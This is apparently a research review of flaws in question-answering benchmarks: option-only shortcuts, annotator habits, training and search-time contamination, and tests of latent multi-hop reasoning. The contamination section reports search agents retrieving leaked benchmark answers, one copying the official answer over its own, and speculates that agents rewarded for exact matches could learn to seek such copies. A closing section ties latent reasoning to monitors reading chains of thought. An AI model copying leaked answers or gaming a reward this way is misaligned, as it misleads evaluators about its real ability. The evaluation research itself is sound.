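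Many of the shortcuts stop working when the solver has to search for paragraphs instead of being given them, because it can't look for the only animal among ten paragraphs if there are millions. Min and colleagues' one-paragraph model scored 38.4 in the full-wiki setting, about ten points below the best system. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) checked whether the passages that a search system returned for MuSiQue questions contained the answer to each hop. They did for 68.5% of first hops but only 18.5% of fourth hops, because later hops concern things the question doesn't name, as does the second hop of a HotpotQA bridge question. To search successfully for the fourth hop, a model usually has to solve the first three, unless it already remembers the facts it would be searching for.

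## Finding the right option without the question

Min and colleagues' model often answered HotpotQA questions from one paragraph, though the questions were meant to require two. A multiple-choice question has a similar weakness if a model can identify the answer from the options alone. Of the three sets, only CommonsenseQA can have this weakness, since StrategyQA's options are always yes and no and HotpotQA has none. Much of the evidence for it therefore comes from other multiple-choice sets.

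### How writers give answers away

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) takes 19 rules for writing exam questions from education research and shows benchmark questions that break them. One question asks for a probability and offers 1.5 as an option, though a probability can't be greater than 1. Another has the options "an abundance of fire", "absolutely zero snow outside", "a plethora of snow" and "frogs falling from sky". Two options mention snow and two mention a large amount of something, and only the right answer, "a plethora of snow", does both. Length can also be a cue, because writers tend to add detail to the right option to make it precise.

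Other cues work only together with the question. In "Who has blood and parents?", the word "who" rules out a vein, a hospital and every other option except a person. Talmor and colleagues found that surface clues hinted at the answer in 35% of the 100 CommonsenseQA questions they analyzed. For example, one question asks how a car gets off a freeway, and the answer, "exit ramp", often occurs together with "freeway". Some wrong options also look invented, such as "ball stopped" in a question about what geographic area a lizard is likely to be in.

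### Ten people's habits

A question writer's consistent habits can also leave cues. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested for this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* by training BERT-base, a small language model of the time, on CommonsenseQA and two other datasets. Their copy of CommonsenseQA had 11,096 questions by 132 people, five of whom wrote about 70% of the questions.

BERT could recognize these five people from their questions, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91, but knowing who wrote a question helped it little with the answer. When the researchers added a code for the writer to each question, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

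They then held out all of one person's questions for testing and trained on everyone else's. Compared with a random split of the same size, accuracy ranged from 7.7 points higher to 3.8 points lower, depending on the person. Some people write easier questions than others, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of habits. They therefore moved 10% to 30% of the held-out person's questions into the training data, and accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points for all five people. If difficulty were the only factor, a few extra examples should have made little difference.

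Ten workers wrote more than 85% of CommonsenseQA, and its official split is random, so nearly every test question comes from someone whose other questions are in the training set. Models trained on that set, such as BERT-large, can learn the writers' habits, so their scores probably overstate how well they would have done on questions from new people. Mor Geva later led the work on StrategyQA, whose test questions come from people who did not write its training questions. Current models are usually tested on CommonsenseQA without fine-tuning, so the writers' habits help them only if they learned from the published training questions or if many other writers share those habits.

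### Showing a model only the options

To check whether the options alone give away the answer, researchers delete the question and have the model choose an option. One question in *BenchMarker* has the options used motor oil, used soda can, used styrofoam plates and left over medicine. A model could choose the soda can because it is the only drink container, which requires no relevant knowledge. It could also infer that the question is about recycling, because the can is the only option that belongs in household recycling. The deleted question asks which item goes in a recycling bin, so the second route uses the knowledge the question was written to test.

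In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) ran 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three sets. All the models scored well above chance when they saw only the answer options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options.

In the *BenchMarker* audit, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet voted on the right option without seeing the question. Their vote was correct for only 14% of CommonsenseQA items, compared with 84% for HellaSwag. If at least two of the three models had to be right, independent guessing would succeed on about 10% of five-option questions.

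CommonsenseQA's low figure is largely due to its grouped questions. For example, "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley" are each the right answer to one of three questions about a river. A model that always chose "bridge" would get only one of the three right, even if it could always rule out the two added options. Most of CommonsenseQA's cues must therefore lie in the match between question and answer, as with the freeway and the exit ramp.

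### Does the model ignore a question it can see?

A model that can pick the right option without the question may still use the question when it is there. InternLM-2.5-7B, for example, scores 89.2% on HellaSwag normally and 74.9% when given only the options. At least 14 points of its score therefore depend on the text to be continued, but the model may also use that text on many of the items it could have guessed.

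A *contrast set* can help to show whether a model relies on a known shortcut. Its questions are chosen or altered so that the shortcut no longer leads to the right answer, and a model that relies on it will do worse. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a contrast set of 820 questions from six commonsense sets. They gave 12 models both the question and the options, and found no sign that the models relied on cues in the options.

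To study how models succeed without the question, Balepur and colleagues (2025) sorted 180 written explanations for ARC answers by strategy. The models sometimes used shallow cues, but more often recalled facts, eliminated false statements or tried to work out the question. When a model inferred a question, it matched the real one 83% of the time if the model chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose wrongly. Written explanations can leave out what decided an answer, as the experiments with planted hints on CommonsenseQA showed. To check for this, the researchers planted cues such as duplicate options, and the explanations did mention them.

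Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for concern in *Does Question Really Matter?*. They tested 17 downloadable models on six benchmarks, not including CommonsenseQA, and argue that models succeed without the questions mainly because of contamination. Shuffling the options made almost no difference, so a preference for certain positions can't be the cause. Replacing the wrong options with wrong options from other questions lowered Qwen2-72B's MMLU score without the questions from 48.8% to 35.3%. Cao and colleagues suspect that models had memorized particular combinations of options.

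They also deliberately contaminated a model by training LLaMA-2-7B on the test questions for 15 MMLU subjects. Its options-only score rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects, and from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 others. This is good evidence that contamination can produce the effect, but it doesn't show how much of the effect in released models comes from contamination.

The result of the replacement test may also have another explanation. In the paper's illustration, the options are Tokyo, London, Washington and Beijing, and the missing question asks for the capital of Japan. When Paris, Sydney and Seoul replace the three wrong options, the model picks Sydney. But Sydney is the only one of the four that is not a capital, so a model that looks for the odd one out would choose it without having memorized anything.

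In the 2025 study, Gemini 2.5 Pro similarly had to choose among a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle without seeing the question, which asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that releases heat). It correctly chose the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. When a gas stove replaced the engine, the model chose the bottle.

Cao and colleagues then removed questions that models could answer from the options alone in at least two of four shuffled versions. HellaSwag scores fell by an average of 22.8 points. Some of that drop is due to chance rather than cues or memory, because a model guessing at random among four options would be right at least twice in four tries on 26% of questions. The largest models still did best on the remaining questions, so their lead did not come only from the removed ones.

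Removing the options would avoid the problem. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) proposes that models answer in their own words and that another model compare each answer with the reference. The rankings of several models changed significantly when they were evaluated this way. The method would suit CommonsenseQA poorly, because many of its questions have a single best answer only among the options given. For example, someone could watch falling water from a boat or a rock as well as from a bridge.

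### An audit of twelve question sets

The tool BenchMarker uses language models to look for three kinds of flaw. To find contamination, it searches Google for each question with its answer and has GPT-5 judge whether the results contain the item nearly word for word. To find shortcuts, it has three models answer from the options alone and guess the missing question. It flags the item if they choose the right option but guess the wrong question, so a model that infers the recycling question from the options doesn't count against the soda can item. Finally, it checks the item against each of the 19 writing rules.

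Balepur and colleagues audited up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 sets: CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, Social IQa, TruthfulQA, PIQA, ARC, OpenBookQA, QASC, MMLU, SuperGPQA, AQuA and SAT mathematics. The table shows six of these sets. The last two columns give the average accuracy of ten models.

| Set | Found online | Shortcut | Two or more writing errors | Accuracy with two or more errors | Accuracy with fewer |
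|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 6% | 4% | 96% | 77% | 89% |
| HellaSwag | 0% | 14% | 100% | 78% | no such questions |
| Social IQa | 0% | 23% | 95% | 79% | 97% |
| TruthfulQA | 47% | 6% | 97% | 77% | 93% |
| ARC | 39% | 6% | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| MMLU | 45% | 9% | 64% | 77% | 83% |

Sets made from real exams, such as ARC and MMLU, had fewer writing errors, but their questions were more often online, partly because study sites reprint exam questions. Across all 12 sets, models scored 81% on questions found online and 76% on the others. They scored 75% on questions with two or more writing errors and 83% on the rest. Overall, they scored 77% both on questions with shortcuts and on those without.

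The tool flagged 78% of CommonsenseQA's questions for having an implausible wrong option and 45% for having more than one best answer. That 45% is twice the share of questions whose official answer Palta and colleagues' raters disputed, so the judge is probably too strict. Across all the rules, the best judge agreed with human labels 82% of the time, while a judge that never reported an error would have agreed 74% of the time. CommonsenseQA's 12-point accuracy gap also depends on only about 40 questions with fewer than two errors. The direction of the gap is plausible, since a model can't reliably pick the official answer when a question has two good ones.

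Removing the contaminated questions or those with shortcuts left the order of the ten models unchanged. Removing questions with two or more writing errors moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Random subsets of the same size changed the order less. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge for seven of the 19 rules, and it may have been more likely to approve questions it found clear, which it would tend to answer correctly. Its final lead over GPT-5 was only 0.3 points.

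Repairing a question set can add new faults. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with extra wrong options written by language models. Average accuracy on it was 63%, compared with 79% on the original, but the share of questions with a correct option marked as wrong rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks how much an element's atomic number changes. The answer is "zero", but the new options marked as wrong include "does not change".

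### Cutting CommonsenseQA to 802 questions

Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, removed questions instead of rewriting them. They started with the 1,221 questions in CommonsenseQA's development set and used seven downloadable models from different organizations. After dropping exact duplicates and any group of questions unlike the rest, which affected only about two questions, they applied three rules:

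1. *Easy questions.* If all seven models chose the right answer with more than 80% confidence, the question was a candidate for removal. A random tenth of these stayed in, so that the set could still reveal a future model that fails at them. This rule accounted for 27.6% of the questions.
2. *Contaminated questions.* If all seven models chose the right answer with more than 80% confidence from the options alone, the rule treated the question as contaminated. No CommonsenseQA question met this condition. As the recycling example shows, a model can also pass this test by inference.
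3. *Similar questions.* A program turned each question and its options into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between every pair. It grouped questions that were unusually close and removed a random half of each group. This rule accounted for 8.9%.

Some questions met more than one rule, and 802 remained. Gupta and colleagues compared the rankings of 29 models before and after filtering using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. It was about 0.97, which means that only about seven of the 406 possible pairs of models changed order. This is partly because removing a question that every model answers correctly can't change their order.

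The filtered set takes less compute to run, but it isn't clearly a better test. Gupta and colleagues compared accuracy with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. For ARC, the correlation rose from 0.783 to 0.845 after filtering. For CommonsenseQA, it went from 0.666 to 0.660, about the same as for a random subset of equal size (0.659).

Scores fell, from 88.5% to 84.5% for the best model, Qwen2-72B, and Gupta and colleagues take such drops as a sign that old benchmarks can still measure progress. But the first rule removes only questions on which all seven models agree with the official answer, so questions with poor official answers tend to stay, as the researchers acknowledge. If all the disputed questions stayed, their share would rise from about 22% to 34%. The estimated ceiling for a model with perfect common sense would then fall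 from 93% to about 90%, and Qwen2-72B would be only about one point further below it than before.

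## Test questions seen in training, remembered facts and leaked answers

Gupta and colleagues' filter can mistake a good inference from the options for contamination, and other studies of contamination have a similar weakness.

One HotpotQA question is about the former name of the animal that the Lomako reserve protects. A model might answer "pygmy chimpanzee" without reading any paragraphs. The question and its answer may have been in its training data. The model may have learned from Wikipedia that the reserve protects bonobos and that they were once called pygmy chimpanzees. If it can search the web, it may also have found a copy of HotpotQA that includes the answer.

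A test result is contaminated if the question was in the training data or the model finds its answer online. Using remembered facts is not contamination, but it lets a model skip the reading that HotpotQA is meant to test. On CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, a model is supposed to use remembered facts.

| What happened | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| The model saw the test question in training | A copy of the question in the training data, and a higher score on such questions than on new ones of the same kind |
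| The model remembers the facts | Right answers without the paragraphs, including to new questions about the same facts |
| The model found the answer during the test | A page with the question and answer among those it opened, and a lower score with that site blocked |

### Copies in the training data

According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), test questions get into training data either because the benchmark's makers took them from the web or because someone put the finished benchmark online. The paper describes a test set as unsuitable if its answers have leaked too, and adds that leaked questions can cause problems even without the answers.

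Researchers mostly test models on CommonsenseQA's development set and StrategyQA's training set, and the answers to both are public. Training a model on StrategyQA's training questions uses them as intended, but any later test of that model on the same questions is contaminated. Training search agents on HotpotQA's training questions is legitimate if the test uses other questions, although the agents may still learn facts from articles used for both the training and test questions.

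In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched large collections of web text for test questions from 24 benchmarks. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces appeared somewhere in the collection. The table shows the percentage of dirty questions in four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | The Pile (text up to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (up to 2022) | Web crawl, January 2025 | Next web crawl |
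|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| ARC (harder part) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| SQuAD | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |

GSM8K's zero in the first column was inevitable because the Pile is older than GSM8K. For reading tests, the researchers searched for the paragraphs and not the questions. SQuAD's paragraphs come from Wikipedia, so its 40.1% mostly shows that the collection contains Wikipedia text. HotpotQA and StrategyQA were not among the 24 benchmarks. The same search would probably find many of HotpotQA's paragraphs, but that would not show that any model had seen its questions.

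Even the 1.0% for CommonsenseQA may be too high, because the search can match short questions by accident. For example, it found "Where do you buy vegetables?" on a page of unrelated lines of dialogue. But the search also misses reworded copies, and AI companies train on data that outsiders can't search. Xu and colleagues also found that papers and blogs spread test questions by quoting them as examples. The StrategyQA question "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" must be in a great deal of training data, because it is in the title of the paper that introduced the dataset.

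Meta searched its own training data with a looser method, which looks for text similar to the question, and got a much higher figure. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counts 30% of CommonsenseQA as contaminated. The researchers chose the cut-off that gave the largest gap between the score on the whole set and the score on its clean part. For CommonsenseQA, the gap was 0.1, 0.8 and 0.6 points for the three model sizes. With 30% of questions flagged, a gap of 0.8 points means the model scored about 2.7 points higher on the flagged questions than on the others (0.8 / 0.3). Some of this small advantage may exist because questions in common wording are easier.

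Contamination is better documented for GSM8K. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024), which collects cases reported by researchers, lists GSM8K as contaminated for Aquila2-34B, the Llemma models and Qwen-1.8B. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) used the same kind of estimate as Meta and found substantial GSM8K contamination in the training data of the first Llama models. On all but one of the benchmarks it studied, larger Llama models gained more from each contaminated question than smaller ones did.

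### New and altered arithmetic problems

Researchers can also check whether a model has learned particular test problems by giving it new ones. GSM1k is a set of about a thousand problems written to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares models' scores on the two sets.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Difference |
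|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 67B | 61.5% | 52.2% | −9.3 |
| Xwin-Math-13B | 61.3% | 52.9% | −8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.9% | 49.5% | −7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.9% | 44.2% | −5.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 64.1% | 59.4% | −4.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 53.8% | 51.6% | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 41.9% | 40.9% | −1.0 |

The paper concludes that some model families, including Mistral and Phi, had overfitted to GSM8K, while others showed little or no sign of it. With test sets of this size, chance could produce a difference of about four points. The new problems might also be slightly harder, which would lower every model's score. Differences in how far the models' scores dropped are therefore better evidence of contamination than any one model's drop.

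GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, changes the existing problems instead. In the problem about Ernesto's and Jayden's ages, the answer is 4, but it becomes 6 if Ernesto is 17 instead of 11 and the wait is five years instead of three. The steps are the same, but a model that had memorized the answer 4 would be wrong. GSM-Symbolic turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. All 25 models tested did worse on the new versions, and the paper took this as a sign that their logical reasoning was limited.

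In 2026, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez repeated the experiment with 20 of these models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. Their analysis did not treat 50 versions of one problem as independent, since a model that can't solve one version will probably fail on many of the others. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change, and five of those changes disappeared under all four of the other prompt formats the researchers tried.

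The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, so some of the drop could be due to harder arithmetic rather than memory. Adjusting for the size of the numbers removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. Still, with only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected, so the result for the other 12 models doesn't rule out memorization.

Newer models seem to cope well with such changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the small open model Phi-4-mini on 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 problems. The stronger models were largely unaffected by rewording, spelling mistakes and changes of layout. All four did badly when the problem included a conflicting instruction, such as a line telling them to disregard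 part of the task. They also calculated answers to problems with an impossible premise instead of pointing it out. Neither failure has much to do with having seen the original problem.

This method is hard to apply to the other three sets. Ernesto's age can be any number because he is invented, but nobody can say whether an invented philosopher used a laptop without being told when he lived. Altering a HotpotQA question in this way requires changing its paragraphs to match.

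### Answers without the paragraphs

For HotpotQA, researchers usually use the no-context test instead, in which a model answers without any paragraphs. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models this way. *Hi-Q* (2026) and *GRASP* (Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu, 2026) present systems that search for evidence, and they use the test to check how much a model could answer from memory. The table shows exact-match scores on this test.

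| Model | Study | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Fang and colleagues | 41% | 35% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fang and colleagues | 39% | 33% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Fang and colleagues | 37% | 23% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Fang and colleagues | 27% | 28% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | Fang and colleagues | 26% | 28% | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini | *Hi-Q* | 29.4% | 23.1% | 13.1% |
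| Gemini 3 Flash | Jenkins and colleagues | 39.5% | 39.6% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5 | *Hi-Q* | not tested | not tested | 25.0% |

Scores from different studies are not directly comparable. Fang and colleagues report several exact-match scores that are higher than the F1 for the same answers. For example, Phi-4 has an exact-match score of 57% and an F1 of 33 when it reads HotpotQA with its paragraphs. This can't happen under the usual definitions, because an exact match always has an F1 of 100. They probably counted longer answers that contained the reference as exact matches, so Gemini 3 Flash might well have beaten GPT-4o under the same rule.

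Fang and colleagues take the scores as strong evidence that models memorized parts of these datasets in training. But a model that had learned Wikipedia and never seen HotpotQA would also score well, since HotpotQA's questions come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Fang and colleagues did not test for this, but researchers could do so by writing new questions about the same articles, as was done for arithmetic with GSM1k. A lower score on the new questions would suggest that a model had memorized the dataset, since a model that knew the facts would do about as well on both sets.

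Guessing can also raise scores, because about 27% of HotpotQA's questions are comparisons, many with only two possible answers. A model that guessed could get half of the two-answer questions right, which would add up to 13 points to its score. That could be half the total for a model that scores 26%.

MuSiQue has no such comparisons, and its makers discarded questions whose first step a model could answer without any text. Both differences probably help explain its lower scores. Fang and colleagues suggest that HotpotQA's age also matters, because it has had more time to get into training data. That would be true of its facts as well as its questions.

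Stronger models remember more facts. GPT-5 scored 25.0% on MuSiQue, nearly twice GPT-4o mini's score in the same study. When GPT-5 helped write search queries for the *Hi-Q* system, it often named bridge entities that the search had not found. A search system can therefore seem to have found the link between two paragraphs when the model supplied it from memory.

Jenkins and colleagues say that researchers increasingly see HotpotQA as nearly solved, because it has shortcuts and models have learned many of its answers. Their results only partly support this. With Gemini 3 Flash, the best search system reached 67.8% exact match on HotpotQA, 28 points more than the model scored from memory. The claim fits better with results from scoring that accepts differently worded answers, such as HyperProve's 91.3%.

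They also propose a way to give less credit for questions a model can answer without searching. They ask the model each question ten times without any text and calculate the share *r* of right answers. The question then gets this weight:

weight = −log₂ *r*

A question the model answers correctly 90% of the time has a weight of 0.15, and one it answers correctly 10% of the time has a weight of 3.3. The method depends only on how often the model is right, so it works whether the model saw the question, knows the facts or guesses well, but it does not show which of these is the reason.

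Remembered facts can also cause errors. Jenkins and colleagues read 50 of their system's wrong answers on MuSiQue and found that in some, the model had relied on remembered facts instead of the evidence it retrieved.

### Contradictory questions and false evidence

Fang and colleagues ran three more tests, this time giving models the paragraphs. In the first, GPT-4o rewrote each question to contradict the original, and models could reply that they didn't know. The researchers counted how often each model still gave the original answer. On HotpotQA, Claude 3 Haiku did so 40% of the time, Qwen2.5-32B 37%, GPT-4o 18% and DeepSeek-V3 13%.

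They conclude that models rely heavily on memorized answers. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which had answered the most HotpotQA questions from memory, gave the original answer least often. A model might also repeat the original answer by taking a shortcut, such as looking for the only animal with a former name.

The second test reworded the questions without changing their meaning. On HotpotQA, seven of the nine models did worse, by 3 to 12 points, and two did slightly better. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the changes ranged from a 33-point drop for Qwen3-8B to a 17-point gain for Phi-4. Memorizing the original wording could explain a drop but not a large gain, so the rewording must also have made some questions easier or harder.

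Fang and colleagues see the large drops for Qwen3 models as a sign that newer models are more contaminated. But without the paragraphs, Qwen3-32B did no better on HotpotQA (26%) than Qwen2.5-32B (27%).

The last test replaced the evidence with false statements. According to the published procedure, a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, first flagged a question as leaked if it could answer it without the paragraphs, repeated the original answer to the contradictory version, or got the reworded version wrong. The last condition also catches questions that are too hard for the model. This may be why it flagged 61% of MuSiQue, not far below HotpotQA's 71%, although models remember far fewer of MuSiQue's answers.

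For each flagged question, a model rewrote the sentences containing the evidence so that they led to a different answer. In the paper's example, the passage's answer changes from Dubai to Mars. The table shows exact-match scores before and after the rewriting.

| Model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% → 42% | 57% → 41% |
| GPT-4o | 69% → 45% | 51% → 39% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60% → 33% | 36% → 29% |
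| Qwen3-32B | 64% → 41% | 35% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% → 41% | 23% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% → 48% | 29% → 32% |

On average, the 11 models lost about 21 points on HotpotQA but only 2 on MuSiQue, where five of them did better with the false evidence. The contrast fits the idea that models had been using remembered answers on HotpotQA, but it doesn't show whether they remembered the questions or the facts.

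False evidence also makes the task harder, because a model that has memorized the true answer has to choose between it and the text, and other paragraphs may still support the true answer. Some of the 21 points may therefore reflect how a model handles contradictions, not how much it relied on memory. GPT-4o scored 49% when the new answer was chosen at random, not much above the 45% it scored when the answer was chosen to contradict the model as strongly as possible, but the evidence was false in both cases.

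### Replacing all the names and numbers

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) avoided most of this conflict by replacing everything familiar in a text at once. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions for each. They made ten invented versions of every article, with new names, dates and numbers. Rules kept the new details consistent, for example by making the numbers of dead and injured add up to the total. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the material, and 15 people checked it in about 200 hours.

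GSM-Symbolic does something similar for arithmetic. The invented versions of each article require the same reasoning as the real one, but knowledge of the real events no longer helps. The researchers tested nine models and marked answers with the help of a language model, so differences in wording should have little effect on the scores.

All nine models did worse on the invented versions when the question required reasoning and its answer had changed with the names and numbers. The average drops ranged from 6.5 to 8.1 points and were usually largest for questions that needed inference other than arithmetic or working with dates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 95.7% of all questions right on the real articles and 92.3% on the invented ones, so its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%.

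The effect was smaller for other kinds of question. On questions whose answers stayed the same while everything around them changed, only three of the nine models did significantly worse. Reasoning at length did not remove the gap. OLMo 3 7B's reasoning version beat its ordinary version by 15.0 points on the real articles and 12.6 points on the invented ones.

Tighidet and colleagues then tested whether models skip the reasoning and recall the original answer. If they do, their wrong answers about an invented article should often match the right answers for the real one. This happened for only 1.0% to 3.2% of the reasoning questions each model got wrong. The researchers conclude that familiar material helps models reason, but recalling stored answers is not the main reason for their errors.

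These percentages are weaker evidence against recall than they appear. The question about an invented space program also uses invented names, so nothing in it would prompt a model to answer about Apollo. A model could recall answers for the real articles and read the invented ones carefully, and its errors would look the same as if it had recalled nothing. But given the size of the drop, such recall can't account for much more than 8 points on average on these articles.

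The study also helps to interpret the LastingBench results. As the researchers replaced more of the names and numbers, accuracy fell until about half were new, then partly recovered as the share rose to 100%. A text that mixes real and invented facts is therefore harder than one in which everything is invented, and LastingBench's false evidence creates such a mixture.

Removing familiar facts completely seems to lower models' scores much less than contradicting them. MemoReason found drops of 7 to 8 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 8 when Yun and colleagues replaced MuSiQue's facts with invented ones. Contradicting the facts in HotpotQA lowered scores by 21 points on average. The tests used different questions and models, so the comparison is rough, but conflict with remembered facts probably explains much of the larger drop.

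### Answers found during the test

A model with web access can look up test questions even if it never saw them in training. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, call this search-time contamination. They tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, and on GPQA and SimpleQA. They then checked whether the pages the agents retrieved included copies of the test questions on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

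The agents retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions, 2% to 4% of the GPQA questions and 1% of the SimpleQA questions. In one case, an agent worked out a wrong answer, found the official one on Hugging Face and gave that instead. Agents were more accurate on Humanity's Last Exam questions whose answers they had found, but those questions might have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and repeated the affected questions. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Since only about 3% of questions were affected, this would change the total score by about half a point.

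That probably underestimates the problem, because copies also exist on other sites. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell further when the agents could only use pages older than the benchmark. Some of the excluded pages may have contained copied questions, though others may just have been useful sources. The Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents the researchers tried almost never opened a Hugging Face page.

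A follow-up, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covered six sets of medical questions and found more leaks on other sites. It distinguished searches that lead to a benchmark's pages, pages that contain the question or its source text, and pages that also give the answer. The main test agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions that many websites copy. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another set, MedQA. Gemini scored 99% with web access and 97% without, so it can't have needed most of those pages.

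Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination can raise scores by up to 4%, based on 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The search agent they tested found explicit answers to only three of these, which could add at most two points. The estimate apparently comes from comparing the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) with its score on the 77 where its searches never led to benchmark pages (20.8%). With so few questions, a four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

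Neither study tested CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA or HotpotQA, but all three could be affected. The problem would be most serious for HotpotQA because researchers use it to test search. An agent that found a copy of the dataset could get the right answer with one search, and a score based only on the answer would not show that it had skipped a hop. An agent trained on the live web with a reward for exact matches could even learn to look for copies, since they contain the reference answer in the required wording.

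The categories from the medical study need adjusting for HotpotQA. Wang and colleagues count finding a question's source text as a form of leakage, but in HotpotQA's full-wiki setting, finding that text is the task. Only pages that give the question together with its answer would be a clear sign of contamination.

Many HotpotQA experiments avoid leaked answers by letting the agent search a fixed collection of passages instead of the live web. The original full-wiki setting uses Wikipedia pages older than the dataset. These pages also match the reference answers, so an agent asked about Buddy Hield's team would still find the Sacramento Kings. But a fixed collection doesn't prevent a model from answering with facts it remembers from training.

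## Testing multi-hop reasoning when the single facts are known

When a model answers a HotpotQA question from memory, a right answer doesn't show that it combined two facts. A wrong answer may mean that it lacked a fact, or that it knew both but failed to combine them. To test combining separately from knowing the facts, researchers first ask the model for each fact alone, then score the combined question only where it got both facts right.

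These tests also make the model answer immediately. With a chain of thought, a two-hop question becomes two easy ones, because the model can write down the bridge entity and then recall a fact about it. Without written steps, it has to connect the facts internally, through latent reasoning. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) give a safety reason for studying this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. If models had to write out even two-step reasoning, people could probably catch dangerous plans by reading it.

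### Early results

In 2023, Ofir Press and colleagues coined the term *compositionality gap* for how often a model that answers both single-fact questions correctly still gets the two-hop question wrong. They found a significant gap in several models. Balesni and colleagues summarize two later studies, both from 2024. In the first, from February, success varied so much with the subject of the question that the evidence was inconclusive. The second, *Hopping Too Late*, found that a model often identified the bridge entity, which links the two facts, but did not use it.

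The order of a network's layers may explain this. A model runs through its layers in order, once for each word it produces, and it seems to store many facts in particular layers. If it identifies the bridge entity in layer 20 but stores the next fact in layer 10, it is too late to look that fact up.

These studies had a common weakness, which is that a model can get a two-hop question right without taking either hop.

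### The Scarlett Johansson question

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, set out to remove such cases. (This is Sohee Yang, not the Zhilin Yang who led the work on HotpotQA. Mor Geva of StrategyQA was also on the team.) Their models had to complete sentences. "In the year Scarlett Johansson was born," one begins, and it goes on "the Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of". The test has four steps:

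1. The model completes a sentence about the year of Johansson's birth. The answer is 1984, the bridge entity.
2. It completes a sentence about which country hosted the 1984 Summer Olympics. The answer is the United States, since the Games were in Los Angeles.
3. It completes the full sentence. A reply of "1984, United States" doesn't count, because the model has written down the bridge entity. Nor does a list of possible countries.
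4. It completes the sentence again with Johansson replaced by "the person", and once more with no mention of a birth at all. If it still says "United States" either time, the researchers discard the question, because the model may just be naming a likely country.

They call the resulting score *latent composability*:

latent composability = questions with both facts and the combined answer right / questions with both facts right

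Suppose a model knows both facts for 100 questions and answers 30 of the combined questions correctly. If it still answers 10 of those 30 correctly when the person's name is removed, those 10 drop out of both counts, leaving 20 out of 90, or 22%. The model may have combined the facts properly on some of those 10, so the score may be slightly too low.

The score also depends on which single facts a model can recall. A weak model that recalls only famous facts is tested on different questions from a strong one, so Yang and colleagues compared models only on questions whose single facts all the models could recall.

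The Johansson sentence would break the paper's own rules. She is American, so her name appears beside "United States" on many web pages, and a model that ignored the Olympics and named her country would be right.

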